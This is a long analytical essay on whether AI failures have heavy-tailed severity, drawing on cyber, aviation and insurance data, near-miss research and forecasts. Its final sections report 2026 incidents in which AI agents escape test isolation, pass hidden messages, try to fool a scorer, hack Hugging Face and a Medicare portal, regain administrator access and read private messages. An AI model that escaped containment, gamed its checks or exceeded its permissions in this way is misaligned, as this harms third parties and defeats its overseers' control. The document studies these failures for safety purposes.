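Researchers disagree more about the tail of cyber losses. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found that, in incidents where organisations lost personal data, the number of victims followed a power law with α = 0.7 above 70,000 victims. The data covered 956 US incidents between 2000 and 2008, according to *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021). That review also describes studies that fitted a lognormal distribution, or a skewed version of it, to breach sizes, and others that fitted a power law with an upper limit to the largest breaches.

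In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest analysed a widely used public dataset and found that data breaches were becoming neither larger nor more frequent, although press reports suggested otherwise. When sizes are heavy-tailed, each new record can far exceed the last, which may partly explain the impression of growth.

More recent estimates of the exponent still differ. Henderson and colleagues' 2026 estimate of 0.74 for malware and other shared incidents is close to Maillart and Sornette's, while the French complaints that Dacorogna and colleagues studied had a finite mean. The exponent depends on how each study groups victims and on the unit of harm. If the number of victims follows a power law with α = 0.7 and the cost grows as the square root of that number, the cost has α = 1.4. The same breaches then have an infinite mean number of victims but a finite mean cost.

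Borrowing an exponent from these fields for AI is risky because the exponent depends on which harm is measured. The exponent for the number of people who receive a wrong answer from a model would differ from the exponent for deaths or financial losses.

### Why aviation could learn from its crashes

Commercial aviation is the most encouraging comparison. The deadliest accident, a collision between two jumbo jets on a Tenerife runway in 1977, killed 583 people. A crash can rarely kill many more people than were on board, so total deaths depend mainly on the number of crashes. In a hazard like this, preventing the common failures removes most of the harm. Airlines, manufacturers and regulators have made crashes much rarer per flight since the 1970s, and deaths per passenger have fallen too.

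Aviation also shows that a flaw shared by many copies of a product can still be correctable. In October 2018 and March 2019, the same flight-control software contributed to two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide only after the second crash. Hundreds of aircraft carried the flawed software, but each crash was limited to one aircraft, and the authorities could keep the rest on the ground until Boeing had changed the software.

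The limit on damage applies to accidents but not to deliberate attacks. The hijackers of 11 September used four airliners to kill nearly 3,000 people, most of whom were not on board.

### Choosing a comparison for AI

These hazards differ in ways that affect how much they can tell people about AI.

| Hazard | Limit on one event | Can it spread? | Intelligent adversary? | Stable technology? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
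| Airline accident | Low | Rarely | No | Mostly |
| Nuclear accident | High | Between reactors, and through fallout | No | Mostly |
| War | World population | Yes, to other countries | Yes | No |
| Malware outbreak | High | Yes, between computers | Yes | No |

The limit on damage depends on what an AI system controls. A program that sorts job applications for one company can harm only the people who apply there. An agent with access to many companies' networks has a much higher limit, and its operator may not know it. Aviation is a poor guide to how much damage such an agent could do, even if the agent fails as rarely as an airliner.

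Contagion, where one failure causes another, determines whether many small harms can combine into a large one. If a model gives bad advice to a million people, the errors are separate but share a cause, so its developer can correct them all by withdrawing the model. This resembles the 737 MAX, which regulators could ground because the crashes shared a design flaw. Malware is a closer comparison for an agent whose failure gives it access to further systems, because each step makes the next one possible.

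Small failures are harder to learn from when there is an adversary, because an attacker, unlike a tsunami, looks for weak points. Once defenders block one route, later attacks will come by others, so a fall in attacks through the first route may be a poor guide to the remaining danger. This applies to people who misuse AI, and it would apply to an AI that worked against its developers. Records of war and terrorism include opponents who adapt, but those opponents were all human, so the exponents estimated from these records may not carry over to a contest with an AI much more capable than people.

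Past losses are also a weaker guide to future losses when the technology changes quickly. Some nuclear experts reject accident statistics for this reason, arguing that every reactor is unique and that each accident leads to changes in the others. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers find stable patterns in losses even though their customers learn and adapt. That defence is fair for reactors, most of which belong to the same generation and run for decades, but it is weaker for AI because developers replace their leading models within months and give the new ones more to do. Most people might be using a different model before the old one had failed often enough to estimate α.

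## What AI incidents so far show about severity

Nearly all recorded AI failures have done little harm, and none has taken away society's ability to recover. Both optimists and pessimists would expect this, and the data are too crude to show whether the tail of AI failures is heavy or thin. Other technologies give only a rough idea of how heavy it is.

### What the databases contain

The AI Incident Database relies on reports from the public and experts. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* puts the database at 1,600 incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find news articles about AI and group those that cover the same event. The monitor separates incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which could have.

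MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* adds severity ratings to the AI Incident Database. A language model reads the reports on each incident and gives a rating from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each of ten kinds of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and damage to privacy.

MIT shows the ratings in interactive charts, but *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* gives some counts for the 1,498 incidents in the tracker on 10 June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) were rated 1 and only 10 (0.7%) were rated 5. The ratings for environmental damage are even more lopsided, as MIT reports only one incident with more than negligible direct damage.

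*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found a similar pattern for self-driving vehicles. It classed 96% of their incidents as negligible or minor and only three as substantial. However, it had to use each incident's rated impact on national security as a proxy for severity, and a fatal crash may have no such impact.

Many of the incidents involve people misusing AI rather than AI systems failing. The largest group in the June data, with 567 incidents, involves malicious actors, such as fraudsters who use AI to imitate someone. Only 314 are in the category for AI safety problems, failures and limitations. MIT also finds that fraud and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents between 2021 and 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. The overall severity of incidents could therefore change because of what criminals do, even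 if AI systems fail no worse than before.

Severe incidents seem to be getting more common. MIT reports that the number of incidents rated moderate or high for several kinds of harm almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, and that the number of high-severity incidents exposing over a million people to risk also rose sharply in 2024. But people were using AI much more and reporting more incidents, so neither increase shows that a typical incident had become worse.

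### Why the ratings don't reveal the tail

Nobody appears to have published a severity distribution fitted to AI incidents. The tracker's ratings can't easily provide one, because they only rank incidents.

Suppose each step on the scale meant ten times as much financial harm. If 10 of about 1,500 incidents reach the top, four steps above the bottom, a power law fitted to those counts would have α ≈ 0.5. If each step meant only three times as much harm, the same counts would give α ≈ 1.1. The average loss is infinite in the first case and finite in the second, and we can't tell from the ratings which is closer to the truth.

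The scale also barely distinguishes among the most severe harms. A 2018 entry that lists aeroplane passengers and crew as the victims, and appears to be the 737 MAX case, is rated 4 for direct physical harm. That leaves one level for everything worse, from a somewhat deadlier accident to human extinction.

Statistics based on the ratings can be misleading too. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* ranks environmental harm highest on a concentration index, and suggests that categories with high values may deserve closer examination. But the index measures how unevenly incidents are spread over the five levels. If every incident had a rating of 1, it would be 0.462, and for environmental harm it is 0.461. Environmental harm comes first because almost none of the incidents did any. (The paper does warn that a high value doesn't mean greater severity.)

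Automated scoring adds more error. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described the tool behind the tracker as a proof of concept. MIT says the tool now agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but two experts can easily disagree about how much harm a short news story describes.

Wang's study of factual errors by language models is the closest thing to a fitted severity distribution, and it shows how sensitive such work is to the severity scale. When Wang reduced the scale from nine levels to five, the number MIT uses, the new ranking of models by tail heaviness correlated at only 0.16 with the original. An audit also found that the AI judges exaggerated severity, with about a third of the answers they scored 2 out of 4 deserving a lower score.

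A pure power law was not the best fit for any of Wang's 21 models. For 13 of them, the best fit was a stretched exponential, which can fall more slowly than an exponential but eventually falls faster than any power law. This is weak evidence against the heaviest tails, because his scale caps even the worst errors at 4.

### What the reports leave out

Journalists are more likely to cover a large failure than a small one, which makes the tail look heavier than it is. Suppose severity follows a power law with α = 1, so for every failure that costs at least $1 million there are 100 that cost at least $10,000. If the press reports every failure in the larger group but only a tenth of the rest, a database built from those reports will contain about 11 failures, including the large one, for each that costs at least $1 million, and α will seem to be about 0.5.

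Companies can create the opposite error by keeping expensive internal failures secret. They also miss some failures themselves, because an AI agent can keep producing plausible but wrong results without crashing.

An older severity scale in the AI Incident Database rates an event in which many people were almost killed as "critical", the same level as one in which they died. Including near misses helps identify dangerous systems, but anyone who used the scale to estimate the distribution of harm would be counting harm that never happened.

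Near misses are also likely to be missing altogether. According to MIT, no more than a few percent of each year's incidents occurred before a system's deployment, so the database contains few of the failures that developers caught in testing. (The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are exceptions that received a lot of attention.)

Better reporting would help with some of this. Mylius told TIME that trends are hard to see because the database combines very different technologies, from chatbots to self-driving cars, without a comprehensive structure. But *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which reviewed more than 750 incidents, concluded that incident reports will always contain some uncertainty. People may never learn exactly how many users acted on bad advice, or whether they would have made the same mistake without it.

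### Fewer incidents per use, but larger losses

Insurers should have better data because they pay claims in money, but they may not record which claims involved AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was in policies that neither mentioned AI nor excluded it. An insurer could pay for an AI failure under one of these policies as an ordinary cyber or liability claim.

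Trout and colleagues therefore used public data to estimate whether AI goes wrong less often per unit of use. Their incident index averages four series, each measured relative to 2023:

- incidents involving generative or frontier AI in the AI Incident Database
- OpenAI's reports of harmful content and its action against it
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and reported child-abuse material
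- lawsuits about generative or frontier AI, of which they found 173 from 2023 to 2025

Their usage index combines the number of people using Gemini and ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text AI models process, and companies' spending on access to models. They count company spending twice because the other measures mostly reflect consumers.

From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting value and the usage index rose to 19 times its starting value, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues also compared individual series.

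| Incidents compared with use | Growth in incidents | Growth in use | Incidents per unit of use, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both indices, 2023–2025 | 3.8 times | 19 times | 20% |
| Public incidents and company spending, 2023–2025 | About 2 times | 25 times | 9% |
| Lawsuits and company spending, 2023–2025 | About 3 times | 25 times | 12% |
| OpenAI content reports and ChatGPT messages, 2024–2025 | 5.1 times | 5.8 times | 88% |

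The direction of the overall result doesn't depend on any one series. When Trout and colleagues left out each series in turn, the 2025 ratio was between 11% and 31% of its 2023 value. When they left out two at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 cases. In the remaining case, which left out both public incidents and lawsuits, the incident index rose to 146 times its starting value. They attribute this rise mainly to missing company data for 2023.

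These tests can't correct a bias that most of the series share. If journalists lose interest in routine AI errors and courts take years to deal with new kinds of harm, recorded incidents will grow more slowly than use even if AI is no safer. The last row of the table is the only comparison within a single company, and it shows a much smaller decline, about 12% in a year. That figure may understate the improvement, because OpenAI could have become better at finding harmful content.

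Trout and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They call the evidence descriptive because there are only three annual data points, and they note that the incident index mixes actual harm with attempts that companies stopped. They also say that the decline provides no information about how losses are distributed.

Trout and colleagues rely on examples for severity. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline later had to honour. In 2025, a solar company sued Google over false claims in Google's AI search results, which the company blamed for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Several families have filed wrongful-death suits against AI companies, and Trout and colleagues expect that each suit could settle for millions or tens of millions.

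These cases make it plausible that the worst losses are growing, but they don't show that the tail is getting heavier. More incidents make a larger record loss likely even if the distribution of losses stays the same. At α = 1, 3.8 times as many incidents would make the typical worst loss about 3.8 times as large. The jump from a refund to tens of millions is much bigger than that, but the refund was a famous early case, probably not the most expensive of its year. If we include older kinds of automation, the 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 did far more harm than any of the later examples.

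Trout and several co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which produced the index, and others work for insurers and brokers such as QBE, Generali and Aon. They have a commercial interest in both findings, because fewer incidents per use make AI look insurable and larger losses give companies a reason to buy insurance. However, their statement that private insurers could cover almost none of the losses from AI disasters costing more than $50 billion does little to help sell insurance.

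### How many small failures could become one large one

The way companies use AI gives stronger reasons to expect a heavy tail. Suppose 3,000 companies each have a 1% annual chance of an AI failure that costs $1 million. If the failures are independent, there will be about 30 a year, and almost never more than 60, costing about $30 million in total. If all the companies use the same model and the failures come from a flaw in it, the average annual loss is still $30 million, but the companies will lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $3 billion in the other.

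If the companies divide evenly among three models with independent flaws, the largest likely loss drops to $1 billion, but losses of that kind happen about three times as often. The actual market is roughly split this way. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for over 80% of deployments, and that three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing services that AI agents run on.

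In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because the model had started to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. A single decision had changed a widely used model everywhere at once, and withdrawing the update corrected the problem everywhere too, much as grounding the 737 MAX took every plane with the same flaw out of service.

Some weaknesses affect models from several companies. Researchers have shown that the same text can bypass the safeguards of many models, and that malicious instructions can spread between agents through the messages they read. Trout and colleagues say that nobody has yet caused a major loss this way. They also count court rulings as a source of correlated loss, since one ruling could make thousands of companies liable at once. Such a ruling would be a disaster for insurers, but it would only change who pays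 for the harm.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are almost inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small faults combine in ways nobody anticipated, and tight coupling means each step follows the last too quickly for people to intervene. Extra safeguards may not help, because they make the system more complex.

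AI agents that trade with one another could have both properties. Suppose a shop's agent misreads a competitor's price and cuts its own. The competitor's agent cuts its price in response, and a supplier's agent reacts to the falling prices by cancelling orders. Every agent is following reasonable instructions, and the losses may spread before anyone notices the original mistake.

Having agents check one another may not solve this. In one experiment that Trout and colleagues describe, two agents received the same scam and both correctly judged it to be fake. But neither verified this independently, and after agreeing with each other they became overconfident that the system was safe.

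Perrow's theory identifies systems that deserve attention, but it doesn't predict how often accidents will happen or how bad they will be. His critics point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. People can also loosen the coupling between AI agents, for example by requiring human approval for large payments or by halting trading when prices change too quickly.

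### What could keep the losses small

Most AI failures so far have affected one company or a few people, and there are reasons to think this will continue. Trout and colleagues point out that most developers who build on AI models keep a backup from another provider, so an outage at one provider need not stop every product that depends on it. AI companies also replace large parts of their software every few months, which gives hidden flaws less time to accumulate.

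A backup works well if a model stops responding, but it is much less useful if the model keeps responding with subtly wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch. Frequent replacement has a drawback too, because each new version can bring new flaws.

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm, and insurers can strengthen that incentive by charging careful customers less. This happened with anaesthesia in the United States. From the mid-1980s, insurers shared their malpractice claims with researchers, who used them to develop safer practices, and anaesthetists who adopted these practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients to one in 100,000. Death and permanent brain damage also fell from 56% of claims to 32%, so claims for these severe injuries declined faster than other claims.

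Anaesthesia is a counterexample to the fear that fixing small failures does nothing to prevent large ones. But each anaesthetic endangers only one patient, and a hospital or its insurer can pay for the worst outcome. A company can't pay more than it owns, so liability does less to discourage one risk of $100 billion in damage than a hundred risks of $1 billion each. Liability can also discourage learning, because lawyers may advise a company to keep an investigation's results secret.

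Slow adoption limits how much damage AI can do for now. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors. But companies' spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that society will have time to adapt is therefore weaker for ordinary office work, where companies may give agents access to money and data without much thought.

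### What survival so far can tell us

No AI failure has been irreversible for society, which is also evidence. If n independent trials with the same risk all end safely, the 95% upper limit on the risk per trial is about 3/n. This gives the earlier figure of 0.3% after 1,000 safe trials.

The upper limit depends on what counts as a trial, which is hard to decide. If each year since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a trial, there have been about four, and the limit is 53% a year. (The 3/n rule is inaccurate for so few trials.) If we count 100 releases of new models as trials, the limit is 3% per release. If we count a billion conversations, it is three in a billion per conversation.

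All these calculations are correct if the trials are comparable. A billion conversations are good evidence that another conversation with the same chatbot won't end civilisation, but very weak evidence about an agent that runs a data centre.

The limit becomes much weaker if the risk rises as AI improves. After ten safe generations of models with equal risk, the upper limit for each would be 26%. If the risk doubled with every generation, the same record would be consistent with a risk of up to 86% in the tenth, because the earlier, lower-risk generations would provide little evidence about it. The record would set no upper limit for the eleventh. It would also be consistent with no risk in any generation.

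Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) raised a more philosophical difficulty called the "anthropic shadow". People can only study a history that someone survived, so disasters that tend to kill everyone will be underrepresented in the record. Suppose a disaster had a 50% chance of happening in the past, and a 10% chance of leaving survivors if it did. Only about 9% of worlds that still have people would have the disaster in their history. People who estimated the risk from how often such disasters appear in their history would put it far too low.

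Critics reply that survival is evidence of safety. Suppose there are 100 safe worlds and 100 dangerous ones, and everyone dies in 90 of the dangerous ones. People survive in 110 worlds, 100 of which are safe, so someone who is still alive should think their world is probably safe. The disagreement is about whether people may treat their own survival as evidence, given that they could never have observed the alternative.

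For AI, this dispute matters less than the problem of changing risk. An anthropic shadow hides only disasters that leave no observers, so it can't explain why no AI disaster has killed a million people. A simpler explanation is that powerful AI hasn't existed for long.

### Whether an AI catastrophe would be the last

The record contains no AI catastrophe, so we can't tell from it how many catastrophes would be irreversible. Forecasts do show what informed people believe. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent track record on short-term forecasts) estimated several risks up to 2100. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant an event that killed at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

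Dividing the median forecast for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of the chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction.

| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | Experts on AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.07% | 2% |
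| Nuclear war | Experts on nuclear war | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Engineered pandemic | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Engineered pandemic | Experts on biological risk | 3% | 1% | 33% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that an AI catastrophe was around ten times as likely to lead to human extinction if it happened. The AI experts were much more worried about AI overall, yet their forecasts implied a chance of extinction after an AI catastrophe that was not much higher. The biological experts' forecasts implied an even higher chance of extinction after a catastrophe caused by an engineered pandemic.

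These percentages are approximate. The person with the median forecast for catastrophe may not be the one with the median for extinction, so the ratio of the two medians may not match what any individual believed. The forecasts also predate ChatGPT, and nobody has a track record of predicting events in 2100. The percentages count only extinction, so they leave out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI.

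Extinction would kill about ten times as many people as the smallest event the tournament counted as a catastrophe. If both came from the same power law, the forecasts for AI would imply an α of 0.6 to 0.75, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 for nuclear war. But the forecasters may have been thinking of an AI that kills people deliberately, to keep them from interfering with its plans, rather than of an unusually large accident. In that case they would have little reason to expect it to stop at a tenth of humanity.

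## Whether near misses are learned from, and the agent incidents of 2026

The optimistic view of AI failures assumes that people who survive a small failure will act on it. Researchers who studied near misses at space agencies, airlines and factories have often found that people become less careful afterward. AI companies had dozens of near misses in 2026, so we can start to check how they respond.

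### How luck makes a danger look smaller

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), the decision researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley put people in charge of a simulated Mars rover. Participants learned that there was a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm and that driving through one had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Half also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About three-quarters of this group chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others.

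For both groups, driving had a 38% chance of destroying the rover. Several safe trips can be a good reason to doubt a figure like 40%, since a rover facing that risk would survive three storms in a row only 22% of the time. But the participants who knew about the earlier storms gave the same 40% estimate as everyone else and were more willing to accept the risk.

In another of their experiments, students, NASA staff and contractors judged a fictional manager who had skipped safety checks before launching a spacecraft. In one version, nothing went wrong. In the other two, a flaw appeared, and the sun happened to be in a position that saved the mission in one and doomed it in the other. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions, and participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free launch.

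Near misses can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found in 2012 that the reaction depends on which details people hear. People who heard only that a house had come through several hurricanes became less inclined to protect it, while those who also heard that a tree had fallen on a neighbour's car became more inclined to protect it.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how an organisation can get used to danger. In 1981, after the second space shuttle flight, engineers found that hot gas had damaged a rubber seal in one of the boosters, although the design allowed for no damage. As more shuttles returned safely with damaged seals, NASA began to treat some damage as normal. In January 1986, on the 25th flight, a seal failed in cold weather and seven astronauts died.

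Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It doesn't require anyone to break a rule, because the rule changes a little after each success. Even a famous disaster may not end it. In 2003, a piece of insulating foam fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia, and investigators found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the earlier missions they had pictures of.

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) explains why people can reasonably disagree about a near miss. When two planes almost collide, an airline can conclude either that collisions are a danger or that its safeguards work. The paper recommends that organisations with few accidents study each one in detail, from several people's points of view, and imagine how it could have gone differently. This gets more information out of a rare event, though people can also imagine histories that suit them.

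### Why aviation learns from near misses

In December 1974, an airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. Their airline warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

In 1976, the US aviation regulator set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to fix this. Pilots and controllers have sent about two million reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it has learned. People who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

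It is hard to say how many lives this has saved, because aircraft, training and radar improved during the same decades. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) tested more directly whether US airlines learned from experience, using records from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They didn't improve after near misses that looked harmless, even though aviation handles near misses better than any other industry.

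### When small accidents predict large ones

The hope that small failures help prevent large ones has a long history in factories. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, claimed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Many managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones in the same proportion.

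Critics such as the safety consultant Fred Manuele point out that Heinrich's original records are lost, so nobody can check the ratio. It also varies a lot between industries. Even a correct ratio would not show that minor and major injuries have the same causes. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and an independent panel found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that its refineries were safe. When the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, executives were on board to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious injury. (In nuclear power, too, accidents became rarer before the two costliest ones.)

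Heinrich's idea works better if people count only the small events that could have grown into the large one. On an oil rig, a gas leak is a much better sign of explosion risk than a sprained ankle. For AI, an agent that gets out of its test environment is closer to the gas leak, while a chatbot's wrong answer about history is closer to the sprained ankle. In 2026, several companies had agents get out of their test environments.

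### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models, running as agents, could break into software. It had turned off some safeguards so that the test would show the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to keep them off the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway, found login details that other people had exposed online, and used them to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

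Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating why the agents had carried out the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately but found a way to leave one another messages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

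The incident began when OpenAI gave agents tasks without realising they were impossible. The agents looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers. But they believed that the automated scorer would read their records and reject any answer obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not built this check, so the agents could have cheated successfully straight away. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

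Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for the answers themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Whether agents are looking for answers or trying to defeat the scorer affects what developers should fix. Developers can keep answers out of reach, but agents trying to defeat the scorer may target any form of supervision. Some agents had already started to do this. Wijk and colleagues found that an agent had disguised its actions in about 7% of the records they assessed, always on a small scale.

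A Hugging Face engineer told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. But many agents joined in the attack even though they recognised that it went beyond their assigned task. At least one refused, and a passage quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* shows that agent concluding that another agent's activity was malicious.

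The direct harm was modest. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of code and published a small amount of private data. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests. Its security team worked full-time for two weeks dealing with the attack, according to Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA*, a French report on a later lawsuit.

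Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to agents inside its own systems. While investigating, it found stolen Hugging Face login details and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. The programmer Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled those login details.

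By then the attack had been over for a week. Many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. OpenAI hadn't noticed the attack and didn't stop it, so the short duration isn't evidence that its containment worked.

The incident inside OpenAI was arguably worse. On 19 July, agents gained full control of part of its cloud computing system. Removing one group of agents was not enough, because agents running on a different model found keys and code that the earlier ones had left behind and used them to become administrators again. OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created, rebuilt the affected systems and shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

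OpenAI began containing the agents on 20 July. That was 12 days after agents in these tests first reached the internet, on 8 July, and 73 days after the first escape attempt that OpenAI describes.

### What OpenAI had already seen

That first attempt was on 8 May, when an agent couldn't open some files it needed for a spreadsheet and tried to break out to get them. Within a week, agents in separate training runs were leaving each other notes. OpenAI then had several chances to react:

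- On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared service until it crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They closed that route, and testing resumed two days later.

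By 8 July, agents had found a new way to leave messages. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for its incident response did not understand at the time why the messages mattered.

This looks a lot like the Mars rover experiment. On 27 June, staff knew that agents were doing something they shouldn't, but it hadn't caused any harm yet. In fairness, security teams see many alerts, most of them harmless, and the important ones are easy to pick out afterwards. The decision on 7 July is harder to excuse, because staff had just found that agents had taken over a shared service.

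An AI can also learn from a small failure if the failure happens during training and nobody corrects it. This may have happened with the agents behind the July attack, which OpenAI trained during the period when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI doesn't say that the training taught them to do this, but a model that gets better scores by using a loophole will tend to learn to use it. Optimists usually count only what people learn from small failures.

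NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* describes former employees' accounts to reporters that staff had warned OpenAI's leaders about weak security since before ChatGPT. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. The warnings were mostly about spies and thieves rather than agents, but the pressure to keep up resembles the schedule pressure Vaughan found at NASA.

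### The other incidents

The attack led companies to look for similar cases, and they found some. OpenAI reviewed billions of past agent runs and found that on 19 June an agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent read internal files, but OpenAI found no sign that it had opened patients' records.

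Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI had recorded the case by 12 August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September. It then emailed an address for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the case nine days after the email.

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which it had mistakenly connected models to the internet during tests, the Hindustan Times reported. In one, a model attacked a real business because its name resembled that of the fictional target. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests in the first three cases dated back to April.

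Later cases involved products as well as tests. Meta's assistant Muse read an employee's private messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. The employee found out when Muse sent a reminder to answer one of the messages. Meta called such cases isolated and blamed several on hallucination, in which a model makes things up. According to the same article, xAI's assistant tried and failed 31 times in five days to reach employees' accounts at a security company, even after one owner had told it four times not to act on its own.

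The table compares the main cases. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Case | Harm | Time to detection | Time to disclosure | Effects undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal, 19 June | Agent read non-public files | Up to 54 days | 83 days, to the agency | Nothing reported damaged, but the agent had read the files |
| Anthropic, four test failures | Models read or downloaded personal data, deleted records, compromised accounts and spread a malicious program | – | Three to four months for the oldest | Unclear for the deleted records |
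| OpenAI, 20 September | Agent contacted an outside chatbot | Minutes | 5 days | OpenAI stopped the run after about two more hours |
| OpenAI, disclosed 18 November | None; agent wrote scripts to copy emails secretly but never ran them | – | A few weeks | Nothing to undo |
| Google, reported in November | Unsanctioned attempt to hack a non-profit using Gemini agents | – | – | – |
| Meta, reported in November | Muse read private messages | When Muse mentioned one | Through the press | No, Muse had read the messages |

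None of these cases came close to causing irreversible harm to society, but some of the harm to the people affected was permanent, because a company that shuts off an agent's access still can't be sure of making a stolen file private again.

### Faster detection, repeated escapes

Optimists can point to many responses to failures. On 20 July, the same day it was removing agents from its own systems, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which described how the company had handled failures in an earlier model that worked on long tasks. It had paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Barak and Anthropic hope developers will respond to every failure in much the same way.

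After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised stricter isolation and more computing power for monitoring agents' written reasoning, as ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports. It also changed its training so that models will earn rewards for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*. This is probably the most encouraging change, because the trouble started with impossible tasks, a cause that software patches alone would not address.

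OpenAI also has evidence that its ordinary safeguards help. When it repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses in public, it found that the agents' tendency to attack the surrounding systems can fall more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold drop would have meant about seven agents joining the July attack instead of 700. Seven could still matter because the agents shared what they found.

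On 20 September, an agent escaped again during a training run, and OpenAI paused training for a second time. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades OpenAI had made over the summer had proved insufficient. Three days after OpenAI announced the pause, Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. The pause lasted less than a week, ending on 1 October according to a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November.

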